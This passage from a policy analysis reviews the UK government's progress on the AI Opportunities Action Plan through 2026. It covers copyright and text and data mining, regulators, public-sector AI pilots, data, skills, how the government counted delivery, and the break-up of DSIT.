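The government has started to take some powers over AI by another route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and health. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. In October, Narayan told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks, and promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

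A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to come. Smith reads it far more broadly, and thinks ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. An AI developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company builds on its model.

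Even on Smith's reading, this falls short of what DSIT promised in 2025. The power would depend on a connection to an essential service and ministers would choose when to use it, whereas a general testing duty would apply to every frontier model before release. Reynolds can therefore oppose the duty while his colleagues take the power, though the distinction may not reassure foreign developers much. Smith also complained that the clause arrived too late for Parliament to have more than almost no time to examine it, which a consultation in spring 2025 would have avoided. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still not law when Burnham spoke six days later.

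### Copyright and the opt-out

In recommendation 24, Clifford asked the government to make the rules on text and data mining "at least as competitive as the EU". Text and data mining means copying large bodies of work so that a computer can analyse them. Training an AI model usually involves it. British law allows it without permission only for non-commercial research on material the researcher can lawfully access. EU law also allows it for commercial purposes, unless the rights holder has opted out.

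DSIT answered by citing the consultation that the government had opened in December 2024. It gave the delivery date as "End of 2024", which had passed before the response came out, so the entry was already complete and committed ministers to no reform.

The consultation offered four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, allow data mining for any purpose with no opt-out, or follow the EU and allow it unless rights holders opted out. Ministers preferred the last, with rules to make developers more open about the works they used. AI companies wanted an exception because licensing millions of works one by one is slow and expensive, and because they can train in countries with looser rules. OpenAI asked for a broad exception with no opt-out.

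Musicians, writers, publishers and film-makers objected that the proposal reversed the normal rule, under which someone who wants to copy a work has to ask permission. Opting out is also difficult in practice. A photographer can put a machine-readable notice on her own website, but not on every copy of her pictures that other people have posted. To enforce her opt-out, she would have to know that a developer was using her work. A developer that is allowed to copy for free by default also has less reason to pay for a licence.

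About 11,500 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Among those who used the government's online form, 88% wanted licences in every case and 3% backed ministers' preferred option. These results are very good evidence that the compromise had failed to reassure the people it was meant for. They don't reliably measure public opinion, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation.

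### The fight over the Data Act

Parliament took up the argument before ministers had analysed the responses. The Data (Use and Access) Bill dealt with matters such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data, and contained no copyright reform. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, used it to propose that AI developers disclose which copyright works they had copied. Her amendments addressed enforcement and did not change the exception itself. Owners cannot sue over copying or negotiate a price for it if they cannot find out that it happened.

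The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of this in the spring of 2025, but the Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed them each time. Ministers argued that they should not settle one part of copyright policy before considering the rest. The peers eventually gave way and the bill became law in June. In return, the law required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months, by 18 March 2026.

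The delay changed the government's position. In evidence published by UK Parliament before the report, a minister called it "a genuine reset moment". After the report was published, another minister told peers that the government would work on digital replicas, the labelling of AI output and ways for creators to control their work online. On the main dispute, she conceded that "we have not as yet found a solution", according to Parallel Parliament. Clifford had written that the uncertainty needed to be resolved urgently.

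At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, partly because "it is currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" under the country's unreformed copyright law. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed. One that copies without permission generally risks a civil claim from the owner, but criminal liability is unlikely.

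The claim fails as safety policy because UK copyright law restricts training only in Britain, whereas the risks that worry Burnham come from models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. If the government ever carried out recommendation 24, it would also remove the barrier that Narayan offered as a substitute for a bill.

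### A licensed British data set

Clifford also proposed a way for copyright owners to earn money from AI. Developers in the UK and abroad would license the data set of British media in recommendation 13, which he suggested building with institutions such as the British Library, the Natural History Museum, the National Archives and the BBC. DSIT said only that it and the culture department would talk to possible partners about what role, if any, the government should have.

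The result was the Creative Content Exchange, announced in the government's June 2025 plan for the creative industries as a marketplace for buying, selling and licensing digitised cultural and creative material. This is close to Clifford's idea but leaves out the difficult part of creating a training set, which is to digitise the material, establish who owns the rights and assemble enough of it to interest a developer.

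Recommendations 13 and 24 are also in some tension, because the more material developers can mine for free, the less they will pay for a licensed collection. The exchange could still sell material under an EU-style exception, because the exception covers only works that a developer can already lawfully access, and much of what museums and archives hold has never been online. The exchange's prospects for selling material already on the open web depend heavily on the copyright decision that ministers have postponed.

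### The regulators

Britain has no single AI regulator. Existing bodies, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, apply general principles like fairness and transparency in their own fields. Recommendations 25 to 27 were meant to improve this system by funding AI expertise at regulators, telling them to support safe innovation, and speeding up AI in priority sectors. After a year, the law firm Lewis Silkin and the news service MLex found that the government had done least on regulation.

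The wording of the response made this likely. DSIT had promised only to review regulators' funding needs. Departments would stress safe innovation in their guidance only where they had identified a problem. DSIT gave the work on priority sectors to the Regulatory Innovation Office, a unit created in 2024 to speed up approvals of new technology, and promised an update by summer 2025.

The most substantial proposal since then is the AI Growth Lab, on which the government sought evidence in October 2025. Companies would test AI products under supervision while regulators relaxed particular rules. The proposal goes beyond the ordinary regulatory sandboxes in recommendation 27 and resembles the central body Clifford suggested as a fallback.

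Politicians disagree about whether stronger individual regulators would be enough. Lord Harper, a Conservative, defended the existing model in a June 2026 debate published by Parallel Parliament, arguing that regulators should balance AI principles against their duties on growth and innovation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often know less about the risks. More money would help a health or finance regulator supervise hospitals or banks that use AI, but it would not by itself give the regulator power over the company that built the model.

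## Public services, data and skills, and how progress was counted

### From pilot to national service

Clifford's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method for public services takes up twelve recommendations. An AI lead for each of the government's missions looks for problems that AI might solve, while a central team tracks what the technology can do and talks to suppliers. Officials then decide whether to build a tool, buy one or run a competition, and test a prototype. Clifford wanted them to get small sums for this quickly, with extra controls only as the spending grew. A tool that works goes to a central scaling service. Scaling is the hard part in Britain because councils, hospitals and schools make many of their own decisions about software.

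Extract has been through most of these stages. It turns planning documents into data, and the UK government says it takes two minutes to pull out the key information. In its January 2026 progress report, the government expected to offer Extract to every council by that spring and to free up thousands of hours of planning work. Neither document gives an error rate, and planners would save much less time if they had to check every result against the original.

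Minute, which transcribes and summarises meetings, had reached 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities by January 2026. At about 45 people per authority, it was still closer to a large pilot than a national service. The housing and local government ministry was developing a version for all councils. The government said Minute reduces the time officials spend on meeting notes but did not say by how much.

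The widest use is in the NHS, where AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. This is an achievement, though the figure doesn't show whether patients were diagnosed sooner. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as Technology Secretary, wrote that AI was halving treatment time for strokes. But Deb Kelly had her stroke two years before Starmer's speech, so at least some hospitals were using the technology well before Clifford wrote the plan.

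The government followed Clifford's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method most closely with a tool to help planners decide applications. It first set a measurable target of halving the time taken to decide the most straightforward cases, then published a tender in November 2025. Regional trials were due by May 2026 and national use in 2027. AI tutoring could reach up to 450,000 children on free school meals, but the government had yet to launch the tenders when it reported on progress in January 2026. It said in that report that it had laid the foundations "to begin properly scaling products across 2026 and beyond", which fairly describes how far the method had got after a year.

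### Old systems and missing numbers

The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had warned that this would be slow. Its March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, described an "uphill struggle" to get AI adopted across the public sector, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). One reason is that departments run many old computer systems, and AI tools can do little with records they cannot reach or read.

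The committee told the government to track the money for fixing these systems and to act where progress was slow. DSIT first promised to do this by January 2026, then by May, and then by autumn. In a May 2026 letter to the committee, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises, DSIT also moved the deadline for improving how government buys AI from January to September. It said the delays came from finding staff, reorganisation and the need to embed the work across government. However, departments could already use a purchasing system with 598 AI suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms.

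Three days later DSIT told the committee that it could not rank the government's old systems by priority. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) gives the reasons: the 2024 data were incomplete, nobody had updated them, and the severity scores did not match actual inefficiency well. This is a more basic problem than a missed deadline, because tracking the repair money is much less useful if officials do not know which repairs matter most.

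The government also lacks a complete count of the AI it uses. In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that departments had no single compulsory system for reporting every tool in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He added that work under the plan was improving the reporting. Until it does, ministers can name successful tools but cannot say how many pilots failed or stalled, and they need that number to judge whether Scan, Pilot, Scale works.

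Staffing is another constraint. Digital, data and cyber specialists make up about 5% of the civil service, and the government wants 10% by 2030, according to a July 2026 letter from DSIT's top official, Emran Mian, published by UK Parliament. He wrote, "We do not have clear AI demand forecasts". Clifford had proposed paying AI staff at least 75% of private-sector rates. Mian's department planned to reform digital pay by the last quarter of 2026/27, about two years after the plan came out, but he did not say what percentage of private-sector rates it would pay.

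Critics also thought the plan neglected public trust. The University of Birmingham's commentary *The UK's AI Action Plan*, published after the launch, called trust "a major blind spot" and warned that people might see the programme as favouring large corporations. In a later session published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked Narayan whether the country could realise AI's benefits without public trust.

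Kendall accepted the point in her foreword to the progress report, writing that the government would succeed only if people were confident that AI is safe. She offered a large training programme and a Future of Work Unit to study AI's effect on employment. In October 2026 Burnham's Chancellor, John Healey, added £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury. These measures might reassure people who fear losing their jobs, but they do less for people who worry that a council will use AI to make a bad decision about them. A national roll-out of planning tools also depends on people trusting councils to use AI well.

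### The National Data Library

For the library, Clifford asked the government to identify at least five high-impact public data sets quickly, influence what data public bodies collect, and publish guidelines for releasing data in a form AI can use. He also wanted it to give researchers access to computing power and proprietary data together, pay for valuable new data sets, and reward researchers and companies that open up private ones. DSIT promised only to explore all of these requests and to publish details by summer 2025.

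The government gave the library over £100 million in the 2025 Spending Review. By January 2026 it had published the guidelines and launched the first in a series of open calls, asking researchers and businesses which public data they want. Asking them makes sense, but it shows that the work was still at an early stage a year after Clifford asked for five data sets "rapidly".

The government and Wellcome, a medical charity, have committed up to £600 million to a Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give researchers a single secure way to access health records from across the country. The service appointed its chief executive only in January 2026. For education, the government was developing a store of curriculum and assessment material to make AI tools more accurate for teachers. Neither project was a finished service at that point. In a written parliamentary answer in February,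 Baroness Lloyd said smaller "kickstarter" projects were making high-impact data sets available to AI researchers, but she did not name them.

The guidelines may prove more useful than they sound. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which campaigns for better access to data, found that chatbots often give wrong answers about public services even though their developers scrape government sources. The ODI's *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* attributes this to the format of much government data, which AI tools cannot easily use, so they rely on social media and other poor sources or make answers up. Departments could fix some of this without waiting for the library. But they would still have to reformat their data, and those with the oldest systems will probably find the guidelines hardest to follow.

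### Scholarships, courses and visas

The government did better on skills. Clifford wanted an AI scholarship on the scale of the Rhodes or Fulbright programmes, for undergraduate and master's students. DSIT agreed to explore the right level of study and aimed to have a scheme by autumn 2026. It launched the Spärck AI scholarship, which pays tuition and living costs for hundreds of master's students at nine British universities. A separate scheme, TechGrad, was to support up to 350 undergraduates in 2026 and later up to 900 a year. Together they cover both levels Clifford asked for, though it will take years to find out whether the Spärck scholarship becomes as sought-after as the Rhodes.

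The largest programme by numbers trains people already in work. The government aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, and reported that it and its industry partners had delivered a million free courses between June 2025 and January 2026. At that rate they would deliver about nine million courses by the end of 2030. This figure isn't directly comparable with the target, which is for workers rather than courses, because one worker can take several courses.

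A lack of training may also not be what holds firms back. Feng Li, a business school professor, argues in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that British companies have enough talent but find the risks of large-scale AI too high for the reward, because the rules, legal liability and means of checking AI systems are unclear. Li calls skills "a derived demand", meaning that firms want skilled people once they have decided to use the technology. The IMF economists who modelled AI's effect on British output expect gains from both clearer regulation and more specialists. Li's argument applies better to short courses for office workers than to the scholarships meant to produce specialists.

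In recommendation 21, on immigration, Clifford asked the government only to explore how existing visa routes could attract graduates of the universities that produce the best AI researchers, but DSIT still answered "Partially agree". The difficulty was that the High Potential Individual visa is open only to graduates of universities on an official list. DSIT replied that AI graduates from other universities could use other visas, such as those for skilled workers or founders, and left the rest of the question to the Industrial Strategy.

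The government later went further than that answer, reporting by January 2026 that it had expanded the High Potential Individual, Innovator Founder and Global Talent routes. It also promised to reimburse visa fees for some researchers and doubled the resources of its Global Talent Taskforce, which helps people and companies move to Britain and would now start with AI specialists. For recommendation 20, on headhunting, it set up a recruitment team with staff from companies including Google DeepMind, and the team helped AISI hire its technical experts. One of the two recommendations that DSIT only partly accepted therefore led to more action than many it had accepted in full.

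### What counted as "met"

On 29 January 2026 Kendall published the progress report and an online dashboard, built by Number 10's data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The headline claim was that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions, which Kendall's foreword called "three-quarters of the Plan". The report's introduction makes the narrower claim that the government had "met our commitments against" 38 actions. The report does not define "met", and the two claims differ greatly because DSIT had often committed to much less than Clifford recommended.

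The following four entries show how much depends on which wording one uses.

| Recommendation | What Clifford requested | What DSIT promised | What the government reported in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | At least five high-impact public data sets, identified rapidly | To explore how to do it | "Kickstarter" projects making data sets available |
| 10 | Computing power and proprietary data allocated together | To explore how to do it | Plans to link two supercomputing centres to data facilities |
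| 40 | National AI tenders led by the boards in charge of each mission | To "scope options" | Tenders that let suppliers build regional-scale products in six months |
| 48 | AI champions in key industries, to develop adoption plans | To identify where industry leaders could help | Eight champions |

DSIT did what it promised in all four cases. The champions come closest to what Clifford asked for, while the tenders are regional and the supercomputer links were still described as future work. Baroness Lloyd confirmed that the dashboard counts recommendation 7 as delivered. She also said that the government had delivered six of the seven data recommendations, so the dashboard probably counts recommendation 10 as well. Recommendation 9, one of the six, meets both DSIT's promise and Clifford's wording, because he asked for guidelines and the government published them.

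The government was not always lenient with itself. DSIT's answer to recommendation 24 cited only the copyright consultation, though elsewhere in the response the department promised to act to ensure a competitive copyright regime. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports that the dashboard lists the reform of text and data mining as "yet to begin". Officials could have treated the consultation as the whole commitment, and they were more honest not to. But if a promise to explore was enough for other entries, the total of 38 does not reflect a consistent standard.

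The other twelve actions are more informative. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that the government had met only half the recommendations on regulation, with regulatory sandboxes among those still in progress. DSIT's table lists eight recommendations on regulation, so about four of the twelve are in that group, including the one on text and data mining. Another of the twelve is the missing data recommendation, which leaves about seven. In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), the trade association techUK listed the unfinished work as spreading AI pilots nationally, making AI part of daily work in public services, helping smaller firms use it and resolving regulatory uncertainty.

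The government had therefore mostly finished the actions it could complete by publishing a document, choosing a site or setting up a body. This is partly because it had to run pilots before it could scale them. But "three-quarters of the Plan" is a poor measure of how much of the benefit had arrived, because a simple average gives a set of guidelines the same weight as a national scaling service.

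techUK strongly welcomed the update and thought the new institutions were important building blocks. But it said the government's own research had found that businesses were adopting AI cautiously and unevenly, and that ministers would increasingly have to show that AI was widely used, not just that actions had been completed. This criticism carries some weight because techUK represents companies that sell technology to government, and so has reasons to be polite.

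Businesspeople quoted in City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026), published about two weeks before the count, were less patient. Ben Pritchard, who runs the data centre power supplier AVK, blamed slow growth largely on the availability of electricity. City AM also reported that only £456.5 million of the £20.2 billion raised by leading British AI firms came from government. If the plan aimed to attract investors, that much private money counts in its favour. The article concluded that the plan had succeeded if "measured purely in pounds invested".

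Li objects to the whole method of counting, writing that "activity is not achievement". He argues that dashboards record money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, when the test should be whether Britain's growth is changing. He is right about the dashboard, but growth is a bad test of a one-year-old plan because it responds slowly and to many other things. Better measures would fall between activity and growth, such as the hours a tool saves after subtracting the time spent checking its output, or the share of councils still using it a year later. The government could collect those figures for Extract and Minute now.

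### Who answers for the plan now

Burnham announced the break-up of DSIT in July 2026. Responsibility for AI strategy and AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which works on the state's websites, systems and digital workforce, went to the culture department. Most of DSIT's science and innovation work is now grouped with business policy.

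A new AI Taskforce directs the strategy from the Prime Minister's office. Its chair is Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser who was science minister until his appointment. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small unit that answered directly to the Prime Minister, but its reporting lines are less simple. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) states that Vallance reports to Burnham, while the Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan, who also leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet.

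One good reason for the move is that the Prime Minister's office can put pressure on a reluctant department in a way that DSIT could not. Another is that techUK had wanted better coordination. But the Institute for Government, a think tank, saw little reason to dismantle a department that had improved on what came before, and noted that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and cause a lot of uncertainty. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee was still asking three secretaries of state where DSIT's teams would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

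Separating AI adoption from GDS may cause the most trouble for Scan, Pilot, Scale. The plan relied on a single digital centre inside DSIT to run pilots and sort out data, staff and old systems. Now the Taskforce has to spread AI tools while another department modernises much of what those tools run on. Vallance can still make this work if he has Burnham's attention, but he now has one more department to persuade.

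It is less clear who now tracks the plan's progress. DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit did so and reported to the department's secretary of state, but DSIT no longer exists. The dashboard's UK government web page recorded no updates in its first month, though the dashboard itself could have changed without one. In a May 2026 debate published by UK Parliament, a minister told the Commons that the government had delivered 75% of the plan, the same proportion as in January. Responsibility for the remaining actions has presumably passed to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy, but neither the government's account of the July changes nor its announcement of the Taskforce mentions the plan.
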